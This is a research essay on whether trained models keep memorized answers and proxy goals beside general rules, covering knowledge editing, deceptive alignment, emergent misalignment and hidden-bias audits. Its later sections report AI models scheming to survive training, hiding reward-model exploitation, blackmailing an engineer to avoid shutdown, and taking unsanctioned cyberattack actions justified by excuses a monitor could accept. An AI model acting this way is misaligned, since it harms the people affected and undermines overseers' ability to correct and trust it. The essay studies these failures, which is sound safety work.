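*CaKE* (2025) includes a small experiment on questions for which a shortcut probably exists. The researchers chose questions that Llama 3 8B could answer even when the wording left out the middle step. For example, the model links the Eiffel Tower to Paris without any mention of a country. After they edited the first fact in each chain with AlphaEdit, the model gave the correct new answer to about 65% of the full questions. They conclude that the model reasons through the chain and doesn't simply rely on the shortcut.

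That is good evidence that the model can derive these answers, but the memorized association may still be there. If the derivation adds 4 points to the yen's logit and a lookup adds 1 to the euro's, the model will output "yen". The only sign of the lookup, which was redundant before the edit, would be that the euro scores higher than other wrong currencies.

An answer can also change without being derived from the new fact. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that updating one fact can turn correct answers into wrong ones up to five links away. Researchers therefore have to check for the specific answer that the new fact implies, because a drop in the old answer's score could be damage from the update.

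### Separating stored answers from shallow edits

A controlled experiment could distinguish these explanations by deciding in advance which derived answers a model gets to see. It would work like this:

1. Researchers invent a world of people, cities, countries and currencies, and train a model on it from scratch. The training text states the currency answer for a random half of the people and omits it for the rest. Both halves appear equally often in other two-step questions, so that the model has equal practice in using their cities.
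2. They keep only the people whose currency the model gets right. For those in the second half, it must have derived the answer.
3. They move each person to a new city. They check that the model gives the new city in several types of question, and that its internal activity reflects the new city and country when it answers about currency.
4. They compare how often the old currency survives in the two halves, and how high its logit is even when the model gives the new one.

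If the old answer survived for 30% of the first half and 10% of the second half, shallow edits could explain 10% in each, and the extra 20 percentage points in the first half would be evidence of stored answers. The logits could also reveal lookups too weak to determine an answer.

Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, ran an experiment with much the same design, in the same kind of invented world that Wang, Yue and colleagues used. Niu trained four types of model, five times each. Some used the same layers several times in a loop, and some had a shared memory that they read from at several points in the calculation. Niu then edited the first fact in two-step chains, counting only cases where the model had answered the chain correctly before the edit and the edit changed its answer to the direct question.

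| Model | Gave the answer implied by the edit | Gave any answer other than the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0–3% | 0.4–33% |
| Looped transformer | 4–30% | 10–38% |
| Plain transformer with shared memory | 71–96% | 83–100% |
| Looped transformer with shared memory | 78–92% | 82–98% |

After the edit, the plain transformer still gave the old answer at least two-thirds of the time. Niu regards these answers as memorized, which is plausible because this model never learned to combine facts it had seen only separately. But the edit worked by pushing the model's activity towards the word for the new answer. Shi's results suggest that such an edit can change a model's output without changing what later steps use, so some of the old answers may have been derived from the original fact rather than looked up.

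In the models with a shared memory, the edit changed an entry that the calculation reads again at the second step, and most answers changed to match. In two of the five runs of the plain transformer with memory, none of the old answers remained. Those models had trained on two-step answers as well as single facts, so such training doesn't always produce memorized answers strong enough to override derived ones.

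Neither Niu nor the studies of edited language models compare two-step answers that appeared in training with ones that didn't. Ju and colleagues come closest with their counts from Wikipedia, but they couldn't control which answers a model had seen. Dividing Niu's test questions by whether their answers appeared in training, and recording the old answer's logit after each edit, would supply most of the missing comparison.

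## What the three views predict about learned goals

A trained system can hold a goal in two places, much as it can a fact. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a gold coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Going right was a proxy, a specific goal the agent learned because it coincided with success in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour leads to high reward, and in those levels going right earned as much reward as seeking the coin.

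A more capable system would pick up many proxies early in training. Later, as its world model (what it has learned about how things are) improved, it might also come to understand what its training rewards. Its proxies would then contain a rough version of what training rewards, and its world model would contain a better one.

If the proxies disappear once the system forms a general goal, people can predict what it will do in a new situation from that goal. If the proxies stay, they might control its behaviour in situations nobody tested. If the system never forms a general goal, its behaviour in one context may be little help in predicting its behaviour in another. Most work on this question consists of arguments and toy models, which are much weaker evidence than the experiments on facts and arithmetic.

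### Three places to keep a goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider networks that choose actions by searching for plans that score well on some internal objective. In one of their examples, a system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A system that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward in these mazes, but not in mazes where the doors are blue.

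Suppose that training continues in mazes so varied that the system can't succeed without taking account of what earns the reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- **Internalized goal.** Training adjusts the system's objective until the objective itself matches what earns the reward.
- **Pointer.** The world model describes what earns the reward, and the objective refers to that description without spelling it out again.
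- **Deceptive case.** The system knows what earns the reward but has some other objective. It does well in training so that training won't change that objective, which it can then pursue later.

Hubinger compares a pointer to a duckling's attachment to the first thing it sees. The duckling needs only a way of picking out its mother, not an inborn description of her. But if it sees a farmer first, it follows the farmer, and learning more about ducks won't correct the mistake.

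The argument against the internalized goal is that it stores the same content twice. A system that plans well needs a description of what earns the reward, so its world model already contains one. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that description takes 10,000 bits. An internalized goal has to store those 10,000 bits again, whereas a pointer to the existing description might take 50. A deceptive system's own objective could be as short as "get coins for as long as possible", which might take 30. If training favours systems that take fewer bits to describe, the internalized goal is at a large disadvantage.

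In Hubinger's account, a correct pointer also gets longer when the rewarded behaviour is more complex, because it has to pick out the right thing in every training situation. The deceptive system's objective stays the same length, which is one reason Hubinger thinks deception is likely when the rewarded behaviour is complex. When the behaviour is simple, as with predicting text, the system may easily internalize the goal during training.

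Speed matters as well as length. Hubinger and colleagues describe proxies as a form of pre-computation. People care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. Someone who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that each of these helps. A child with that goal would have to realize that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. This is the same trade-off as the one between storing an answer and deriving it every time, and it is one reason a system might keep its proxies even after it has acquired a pointer.

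### Whether the old proxies die out

Hubinger's talk also contains the clearest statement of the replacement view as it applies to goals. The process has four steps:

1. Early in training, the system acquires a large number of proxies, such as an imperfect coin detector that steers its actions.
2. Its world model improves until it contains a better account of what earns the reward than the proxies do.
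3. A new circuit forms that reads this account and uses it to choose actions. It earns more reward than the proxies, so training strengthens it.
4. The system relies more and more on the new circuit, and "the old proxies die out".

In the deceptive case, training extends the proxies into long-term goals at the third step rather than discarding them, and the system works out that it should do what earns the reward for now. So even in Hubinger's account, old proxies can survive as the system's real aims.

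The argument relies on two pressures, better performance and simplicity. Hubinger thinks performance gains matter most if the outcome depends on the route that training takes, and simplicity if different runs all converge on much the same solution. He cites grokking as evidence of such convergence.

A small calculation shows how differently the two pressures treat a proxy. Suppose an agent has to choose between left and right. A pointer adds 4 to the logit of whichever direction leads to the coin, and an old proxy always adds 1 to "right". The agent then finds the coin this often:

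| | Coin on the right | Coin on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer alone | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Pointer and proxy | 99.3% | 95.3% |

If the coin is on each side equally often, the proxy lowers the agent's success rate to 97.3%, so training weakens it. But if the coin is on the right in more than about 72% of levels, the proxy improves the agent's performance, so the pressure for performance preserves it even though training includes levels where it is wrong. As the pointer gets stronger, every success rate approaches 100% and the proxy makes less difference to the reward.

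If the coin is always on the right, the proxy and the pointer always lead to the same actions, so removing the proxy can't earn the agent more reward. Only a pressure towards simplicity, such as weight decay, could then remove it. As with redundant lookups, that pressure might be too slow to remove the proxy before training ends, or might leave it with a small influence on the agent's behavior.

Hubinger deals with this by assuming thorough adversarial training, in which developers keep adding situations where the system's proxies fail. Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out that this is demanding, because for every objective that is easier to learn than the intended one, developers need a situation where the two disagree. If an objective's length in bits determines how easy it is to learn, a 20-bit objective has about a million shorter rivals and a 40-bit objective has about a trillion.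 One new situation can rule out many rivals at once, so developers may need fewer situations than there are rivals.

Some rival goals may never lead to different behavior from the intended goal in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system whose goal is to have the button pressed will behave the same as one whose goal is to have the lamp lit.

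### Values that absorb other values

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, which Ngo sums up as "grokking values". The main human example is utilitarianism, where someone starts with many separate moral convictions and ends up judging all of them by how much they increase welfare. That person may still keep promises and tell the truth by default, because working out the consequences each time would take too long. But honesty is now a means to welfare, so the person may start lying whenever a lie would do more good.

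In an AI system, curiosity and a habit of collecting tools might similarly merge into a desire for power over the world. The merged goal could also be benign. For example, obedience and human morality might merge into a desire to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

Ngo doesn't expect this process to always finish. The pull towards simpler values competes with conservatism, the tendency to preserve the values an agent already has. Gradient descent contributes to conservatism because it changes a network only slightly at each step. Ngo expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks are less limited by space than brains and so have less need to simplify.

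A commenter on Ngo's post disputed that the older values disappear, arguing that an agent that values three things has no reason to replace them with a fourth just because the fourth summarizes them. In the commenter's view, people model the world at several levels, from individuals to whole societies, and translate their values between levels. Someone who cares about Bob and Alice might, when thinking about economic policy, aim to make people in general better off. That broad aim is a translation cached to save effort. The person's underlying concern is still Bob and Alice, although people sometimes forget this and begin to value the broad aim for itself.

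Ngo replied that finding a broader concept often changes an agent's older values, because those values were never well defined. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their surroundings, and the theory of evolution changed that idea as well as explaining it. Similarly, someone with two moral rules, one of them against lying, may have no way to decide what to do when the rules clash or what counts as a lie. A broader value answers these questions but may change the rules. The commenter countered that someone who wants a gear in a machine to turn once a minute has no reason to change that wish after learning what the machine does. Ngo answered that this knowledge could change what counts as the same gear.

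The commenter is probably right about values that are precise and never conflict, because nothing forces such values to change. Ngo's account seems to fit the proxies that training produces better. A rough coin detector gives no clear result for a yellow button, and "go right" will sometimes conflict with "approach the coin".

In the commenter's picture, the broad value is cached and the specific values are its source. This also reverses the case of facts, where the general rule is the source of the cached answer. If researchers found a broad goal and several specific ones in the same network, they couldn't tell from that alone whether the broad goal came from the specific ones or the reverse. They would have to put the goals in conflict and see which the network followed.

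The commenter also describes a way for an agent to drop a value. Suppose one value adds 2 points to an action's score, but the agent's other values always subtract 5. The first value never changes a decision, so the agent can delete it and save some calculation. But the deletion would change what the agent does in a new situation where the other values don't apply, because the deleted value would have decided the action there.

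Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which values become narrower. An AI that has learned to value resources might undergo further training where money is the only resource. Wanting money then earns as much reward as wanting resources, and the broader value could disappear if the narrower one is simpler. The arithmetic networks lost their rule in a similar way during ungrokking.

Ngo suggests that narrowing could also work against deception. A system that behaves well for the sake of a hidden goal earns the same reward as one that wants to behave well. If the hidden goal rarely affects the system's actions, the network might be simpler without it. Hubinger and colleagues expected such a goal to become locked in because it would have so little effect on behaviour in training, but they allowed that random drift, or any pressure towards shorter or faster solutions, could still change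 it. Removing redundant proxies would depend on that same pressure, so anyone who expects training to remove them thoroughly has a reason to expect it to wear away hidden goals too.

### Whether a short description makes a simple network

The duplication argument measures simplicity by description length. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that description length may have little to do with what training favours. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short codes to likely outcomes, calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. If "simple" refers to a real tendency of neural networks, the evidence has to come from networks. Belrose and Pope think this evidence counts against scheming, their term for the deceptive case. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes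 long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement.

Following a pointer also takes a chain of reasoning, though a shorter one. The system has to retrieve what earns the reward, then work out which action would bring it about. With a proxy, it can go straight from the situation to the action. If following a pointer is as unreliable as chaining two facts, a proxy could persist because it helps when the pointer fails. Pointers should fail less often in systems that write out their reasoning before they act.

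Weight decay favours efficient circuits, which produce the same outputs with smaller weights, rather than circuits that take fewer bits to describe. In modular addition, the rule was more efficient than memorization only above a critical dataset size. By analogy, a few proxies may need less weight than a pointer if the training tasks are few and similar, and more if there are thousands of varied tasks. The duplication argument doesn't establish the point at which the pointer becomes more efficient.

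Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training can change without affecting the rest of the network. Such a design would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep information relevant to goals it doesn't have and couldn't specialize in the one it does. They think networks learn heuristics that activate in particular contexts, and that people say a network has a goal when that is a compact way to describe its behaviour.

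Their example is a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system has an explicit objective, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose. Given enough plans, the system would pick ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but it wouldn't blackmail the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

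The example shows that an internal objective isn't enough to predict behaviour. It is a weaker objection to pointers, because a pointer draws on all the system's information about the world, while the hospital's classifier has information only about past plans.

### Goals tied to contexts

Shard theory applies the idea of a collection of partial rules to motivation. It holds that a trained system has many separate motivations, called shards, and that its behaviour depends on which ones the current situation activates and how they interact. Alex Turner, one of the theory's main proponents, gives the example of a circuit that makes a robot reach for trash whenever the robot's classifier detects trash near the centre of its view. Ngo finds the theory broadly plausible but thinks it neglects systematization, a process that could leave some shards with almost no power.

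*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) proposes an account of when training would favour such a mixture. In this model, a motivation gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. Take a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests it passes with a score from a reward model. The agent might be a "fitness-seeker", which wants the reward itself or something closely tied to it. It might be a schemer, which wants something else and needs to survive training to get it. Or it might have a "kludge" of narrower motivations, such as passing tests (including faulty ones) and flattering the reward model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) notes that all three kinds of motivation lead to the same behaviour when they are optimal, so the reward can't favour one over another.

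The main argument against kludges of narrow motivations is that they do badly on new kinds of task. When no narrow motivation fits a task but the system knows what would earn the reward, training strengthens whatever general motivation uses that knowledge. The behavioral selection model compares this to language models, which learn general patterns more than they memorize particular texts. But language models do memorize some texts, so the comparison doesn't show that a general motivation would remove the narrow ones, even if it gained the most influence.

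There are also reasons to expect kludges. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a system could do very well with one motivation for each. Narrow motivations may also be faster, since they skip reasoning about what leads to reward. A commenter on the same post points out that slowness counts against a motivation only if it lowers the reward, so this advantage depends on how the developers score the system.

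The post also allows for mixtures of general and narrow motivations. A fitness-seeker or a schemer could use narrow heuristics for speed. An AI that mostly has the motivations its developers intended could also have weaker, unintended ones that "fill in the suboptimal cracks in behavior". For example, it might follow instructions in general but cheat on a type of test that rewards cheating. That habit earns reward that following instructions would miss, so it is an exception to the general rule, like "went", rather than a redundant copy of it. Training with flawed rewards can therefore favor keeping specific habits beside a general goal, even if it removes every redundant one.

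*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to study when a general motivation would win out over task-specific skills. On each attempt at a task, the simulated system either reasons about how to earn reward or uses a skill specific to that task. Either method can eventually reach a perfect score. At the extreme, the specific skills could be a lookup table of good actions. Training shifts attempts towards the method that currently scores better, and each method improves faster the more the system uses it.

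Variety matters because practice on one task can also help with others. Suppose practice on a different task strengthens reward-seeking a tenth as much as practice on the same task would, but strengthens the specific skills only a hundredth as much. With 100 tasks, the system learns reward-seeking 10.9 times as fast as it would with one task, and each specific skill about twice as fast. Reward-seeking can then become dominant even if it is rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more tasks this takes.

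That result depends on reward-seeking having a skill advantage on average and transferring between tasks at least as well as specific skills do. The model also includes no penalty for keeping a skill, which one commenter saw as a gap. A specific skill that does worse than reward-seeking is used less and less, but nothing erases it. So the model gives some reason to think that varied training favours general motivations, but it doesn't show whether they replace specific skills or coexist with them.

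The outcome could also differ between training runs. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on which strategies it happens to explore first. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking, which would fit a mixture that is becoming more general.

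### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions about a system that has learned proxies and has had the chance to learn a general goal:

| Situation | A general goal replaces the proxies | A general goal and proxies coexist | The system has many context-bound goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Behaves well | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| New situation where a proxy conflicts with the general goal | The general goal decides | The general goal usually decides, but proxies tip unclear cases | The motivations that the context activates decide |
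| Further training on narrow data | Changes spread to unrelated tasks | Changes spread partly, and old proxies may resurface | Changes stay within similar contexts |
| Search inside the network | One circuit steers many tasks, and no proxy works without it | One circuit steers many tasks, but proxies still steer familiar ones without it | Many narrow circuits, each steering a few tasks |

Behaviour on familiar inputs can't distinguish the views, so developers learn nothing about this question from good results on tasks like those in training.

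Conflicts are more informative, especially when the general goal gives only weak guidance. In the earlier calculation, the pointer added 4 to one direction and the proxy added 1 to the other, so the agent followed the pointer. If the agent can barely tell where the coin is, the pointer might add only 0.5, and the agent would follow the proxy instead. A test in which the right action is obvious could therefore miss proxies that still affect behavior when it is less clear. Researchers would learn more by varying how clear the right action is and checking whether the system's mistakes tend to follow its old proxies.

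How far the effects of narrow training spread should depend on how many tasks share the goal it changes. If one goal drives behaviour in every task, changing it in one task changes behaviour in all of them. Emergent misalignment looks like an example, since training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. However, coexistence also predicts some spread. Ungrokking suggests that a system trained for long enough on a few narrow tasks could lose its general goal and keep only the habits those tasks need.

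Searching a network for learned goals is difficult for the same reasons as searching it for stored answers. A proxy might become active only because researchers switched off the general circuit, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. Several narrow circuits might also together implement a general goal, as the partial rules for modular addition combine into a complete method.

### Where the comparison with facts breaks down

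A general rule implies its answers, so a network that has memorized 100 + 50 = 37 (modulo 113) stores the same answer that the rule would give. A general goal doesn't imply a proxy in this way. "Go right" and "get the coin" are different goals that happened to agree in training, so the proxy is redundant only in situations like those in the training data.

A proxy is also closer to a partial rule than to a table of answers, because it can apply to any number of new situations, while a leftover lookup does little harm outside the inputs it covers. If a proxy behaves like the crude test that a few of the bracket-classifying networks seemed to fall back on, it could be undetectable in training and still control what the system does afterwards.

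Goals may also take up very little space. Picking one concept out of a million in the world model takes 20 bits, or about ten weights at 2 bits per weight, although connecting the concept to actions would take more. Picking out a hundred such proxies would take about a thousand weights, in a network that may have billions. Training would therefore be unlikely to remove them just to save space.

The same calculation weakens the duplication argument. Ngo points out that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts the agent already uses. If the world model already has a single concept for what earns the reward, an internalized goal built from that concept is hardly longer than a pointer. Duplication adds much length only when no existing concept fits, as might happen if the reward reflects thousands of detailed preferences held by human raters.

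The largest difference is that an AI system may be able to reason about its own goals. A network that adds numbers can't notice that it has both a rule and a table, but a more capable system might notice that two of its aims conflict and decide which it prefers. Further training could then build that decision into its weights. A system that understands its training might also behave well in a conflict test because it recognizes the test, and the result would then be weak evidence about its goals.

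Ngo adds that a system might not systematize its values until it meets something new, just as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. A system could finish training with a mixture of proxies, be tested and found to have that mixture, and settle on a general goal only once people are using it.

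## Evidence on whether trained dispositions are general or piecemeal

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, which suggests that narrow training can change a general disposition. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

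### From insecure code to broad misconduct

Betley and colleagues tested their models with open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked the coding context.

Two control experiments suggest that the insecure code was not enough by itself. Models stayed well behaved when trained on secure code, and also when trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Betley and colleagues reason that an assistant can write insecure code for a teacher without meaning harm, whereas giving it to an unsuspecting user suggests malice.

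So the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it is, as well as a habit of writing bad code. Fine-tuning may have connected its behaviour to a concept it already had, rather than building the disposition from scratch, since a language model's earlier training text includes many malicious characters.

One general disposition doesn't easily explain the gap between 20% and 65%. Either something specific to code adds to the misconduct, or code-like prompts activate the general disposition more strongly. The model would write insecure code from either habit or general malice, so we can't tell from its broad misconduct whether a separate habit exists.

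### Why training prefers the general solution

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why a model trained only on bad medical advice doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a general solution, in which the model also behaved badly on other subjects. To get a narrow solution, in which the model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Dubiński and colleagues summarize the result by saying that the two solutions correspond to different directions in the model's activity, and that fine-tuning finds the general one by default.

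Soligo, Turner and colleagues then compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. When they scaled both to the same size, the general one gave a lower training loss. This is close to circuit efficiency as Varma and colleagues define it, since the general solution achieves more for a given parameter norm. The general solution was also more stable, because adding random noise damaged it less. When they dropped the penalty and kept training, the narrow solution turned into the general one.

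This is the best evidence that training can favour a general disposition for the same reason that it favours the rule in modular addition. But it compares separately trained solutions. It shows which one training favours, but a model with the general solution could still have a weaker narrow one too, just as Varma and colleagues' theorem allows circuits to coexist. The narrow solution is also a partial rule covering all of medicine, not a list of memorized answers.

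Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions without using a penalty. They fine-tuned one model on one subject with 29 learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. None produced a model that fitted the training data as well and behaved better elsewhere. This is consistent with the general solution being the default, although a schedule gives only coarse control over which solution a model learns.

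The model also misbehaved more on some questions than on others. Its internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards, so the spread of bad behaviour seems to depend on how the original model grouped the questions. This pattern could come from one general disposition that some questions trigger more strongly than others, or from several dispositions that each cover only some of the questions.

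### A broad disposition behind a narrow trigger

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment. They mixed harmless examples into the training data, or trained on harmless conversations afterwards. They also tested the models that had written insecure code for teaching purposes. The models appeared aligned on ordinary questions. The researchers then changed the questions to resemble the bad training examples, for instance by asking about a fishing trip instead of a road trip, or by asking for the answer as Python code.

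| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

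The second row is the most surprising, because so little harmless chat was enough to hide the problem. The reason may be the training loss. If every training example is insecure code, a model that misbehaves everywhere can reach the same training loss as one that misbehaves only when coding. Once some examples are harmless chats, misbehaving everywhere raises the loss, so the model does better if it learns when to misbehave.

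When the trigger is present, the model gives harmful advice, endorses extreme views and deceives people on subjects unrelated to code, although one might expect it only to write bad code. Its disposition affects many kinds of behaviour but is active only under narrow conditions. Asking whether a disposition is general or piecemeal therefore combines two questions: how many situations activate it, and how much it affects once it is active.

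The conditions that trigger a trained behaviour can be odd as well as narrow. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking personal questions whose answers all fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with many more ordinary examples. They included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, hoping the model would link its strange answers to the instruction. This mostly worked. When asked its name in the format of the training questions, a model trained without the instruction said it was Hitler 31% of the time, while nine of ten models trained with it almost never did. But when the instruction was restored, those nine did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The behaviour seems to have depended partly on the instruction's wording, much as a lookup depends on its particular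 input.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produces two components, one that acts everywhere and one tied to context, and that the remedies mainly weaken the first. If so, their work comes closest to removing a general disposition and seeing what is left. But mixing in harmless data changes what the model learns from the start, so it may create the trigger rather than reveal one that would have formed anyway. The model trained on harmless chats only after the bad training is a fairer test. Little misconduct remained in that model, and it was substantial on only two of eight questions.

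### A list of biases and a common aim

Emergent misalignment starts from one kind of bad behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 audit used a model trained on a list of 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model of this type, the one that suggested chocolate for soup. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

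1. They trained it on invented documents that describe all 52 biases.
2. They sampled several answers to each of many prompts, and scored each answer by how many biases it exploited. They then trained the model to prefer the two best-scoring answers to the two worst. They filtered out examples that involved five of the biases, so that the model would get no practice in exploiting them.
3. They trained it to hide what it was doing.

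They then tested five of the practised biases and the five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. Preference training made the model exploit both groups more, and it still did so after the third stage. If the second stage had only built a separate disposition for each practised bias, the model should not have exploited the held-out ones more.

The documents described the held-out biases, although the preference training left them out. The model needed those descriptions because it couldn't infer that reward models favor chocolate just from an aim of pleasing them. The result could therefore come from one general aim combined with a stored fact about each bias, which is close to what Hubinger means by a pointer. It could also come from weak habits that the documents had already created and that preference training then strengthened together. The model must have exploited the held-out biases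 to some extent before preference training, because another version of the training made it exploit them less.

That other version was trained to imitate the same high-scoring answers. It exploited the practised biases more and the held-out ones less. Sheshadri and colleagues think their filter missed some answers that didn't exploit a held-out bias when they could have, and that imitating these taught the model not to exploit it either. Preference training would avoid this because it uses only the difference between the better and the worse answer, and neither exploits the bias. If they are right, the same material can leave a model with a general aim or with something more like a list of particular biases to exploit, depending on the training method.

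As a stricter test, Sheshadri and colleagues described a new bias in a news article in the prompt, and checked whether the model exploited it more when the article attributed the preference to a reward model than to, say, a mathematician. In the version based on Claude Haiku, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version it grew only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. The Haiku result is evidence of a general aim, since the model can't have a trained habit for a bias it has just read about. In Llama the general aim looks weak, even though the results on the five held-out biases seemed to show one.

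Sheshadri and colleagues also found one internal feature in the Llama model that became active when the model exploited quite different biases, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films, and that also responded to the training documents. They take this as a sign of a common mechanism, but they didn't switch the feature off, and it also responds to chemistry and other technical text. The feature might become active when a bias applies without causing the model to exploit it.

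*Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning to see which words have become more likely. In a model trained on the 52 biases, these included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one bias, as well as "AI", the theme all the biases share. On Spanish text, they included colour words, which match a held-out bias towards naming colours in Spanish answers. So both the specific items and the general theme are still detectable in the finished model. But training on documents full of these words would make them more likely anyway, so their presence doesn't prove that the model has separate habits.

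### What a model says and what it does

The results so far mostly concern answers to questions. Models can behave quite differently as agents, when they use tools and take actions. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and become misaligned more widely. Safety training on chat eliminated the misconduct on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests.

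The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a more serious gap between words and actions in July 2026 while testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and none of its usual cyber safeguards, and in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

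Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also didn't seem to act correctly on evidence that an attack would harm real people outside the test. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other developers showed similar problems.

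This resembles the source-fact test for stored answers. If the model attacked because it believed that nobody real was involved, it should have held back where it recognized that real people would be harmed. It often attacked anyway, which suggests that the belief was more an excuse than a reason. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a monitor reading the model's reasoning could accept the excuse.

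As with edited facts, though, Mythos 5 might have accepted that the target was real when questioned but not while working on the task. It might also have taken the evidence of harm to be part of the test. Or it might have a single, general aversion to harming people that a stronger drive to finish the task outweighed, in which case its aims would conflict but wouldn't be piecemeal. The investigation does show that a model's stated principle can be a poor guide to its actions, so asking a model about its principles isn't enough to establish that a general aim controls what it does.

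### Training on examples and training on reasons

Developers want a model's good conduct to follow from general principles, because no set of examples can cover every situation. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a model that understands its situation so well that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself". The specific rules would then be answers the model could derive from its general understanding.

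Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes tests that put models in fictional scenarios where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time. Anthropic now thinks this was mainly because nearly all of its alignment training at the time consisted of chat without tools, and the good behaviour it taught didn't carry over to agents. This is evidence, from a commercial model, of a disposition tied to the context it was trained in.

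Anthropic first gave a model scenarios very similar to the test, kept the responses in which it behaved well, and trained it on those. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the responses so that the model also deliberated about its values and ethics, training on them reduced the rate to 3%.

A second dataset was less similar to the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself never has to resist a temptation. Training on three million tokens of this advice improved test results as much as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The model can't have been repeating stored responses to blackmail scenarios, because the advice contained none. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories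 about AI systems behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning also continued to behave better than the others during it.

I would put less weight on the drop from 15% to 3% than on the advice dataset.

The filtered examples were the model's own responses, so they mostly taught it to do what it already did, while the rewritten examples contained something new. The rewrites may also have been better written, and Anthropic found that response quality mattered a good deal by itself.

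The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. A model was trained on texts explaining its intended values before it was trained on examples of the behaviour. It followed the values better as a result, including in situations that were not in its training. The chocolate model was trained in the same order, first on documents about a general theme and then on some of the specifics. Anthropic also makes this comparison, and hopes that training on part of a character will bring out the rest.

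These experiments measure how far good behaviour spreads, and training on reasons seems to spread it further than training on examples. They don't show whether the tendency to blackmail disappeared or is merely weaker than the new disposition in the situations tested. Dubiński and colleagues' models also had near-zero rates of misconduct until a prompt resembled the old training data. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

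### The missing experiment

None of these studies removes a general disposition and then checks whether the specific ones still work without it. Lindsey and colleagues came close when they suppressed the chocolate model's general features, but they pushed the features below zero and looked at a single recipe question. A fuller experiment could use the same list of biases:

1. Researchers train a model on documents about all 52 biases, then reward it for exploiting a random 26. A general aim should lead it to exploit all 52, but reward can have built separate habits only for those 26.
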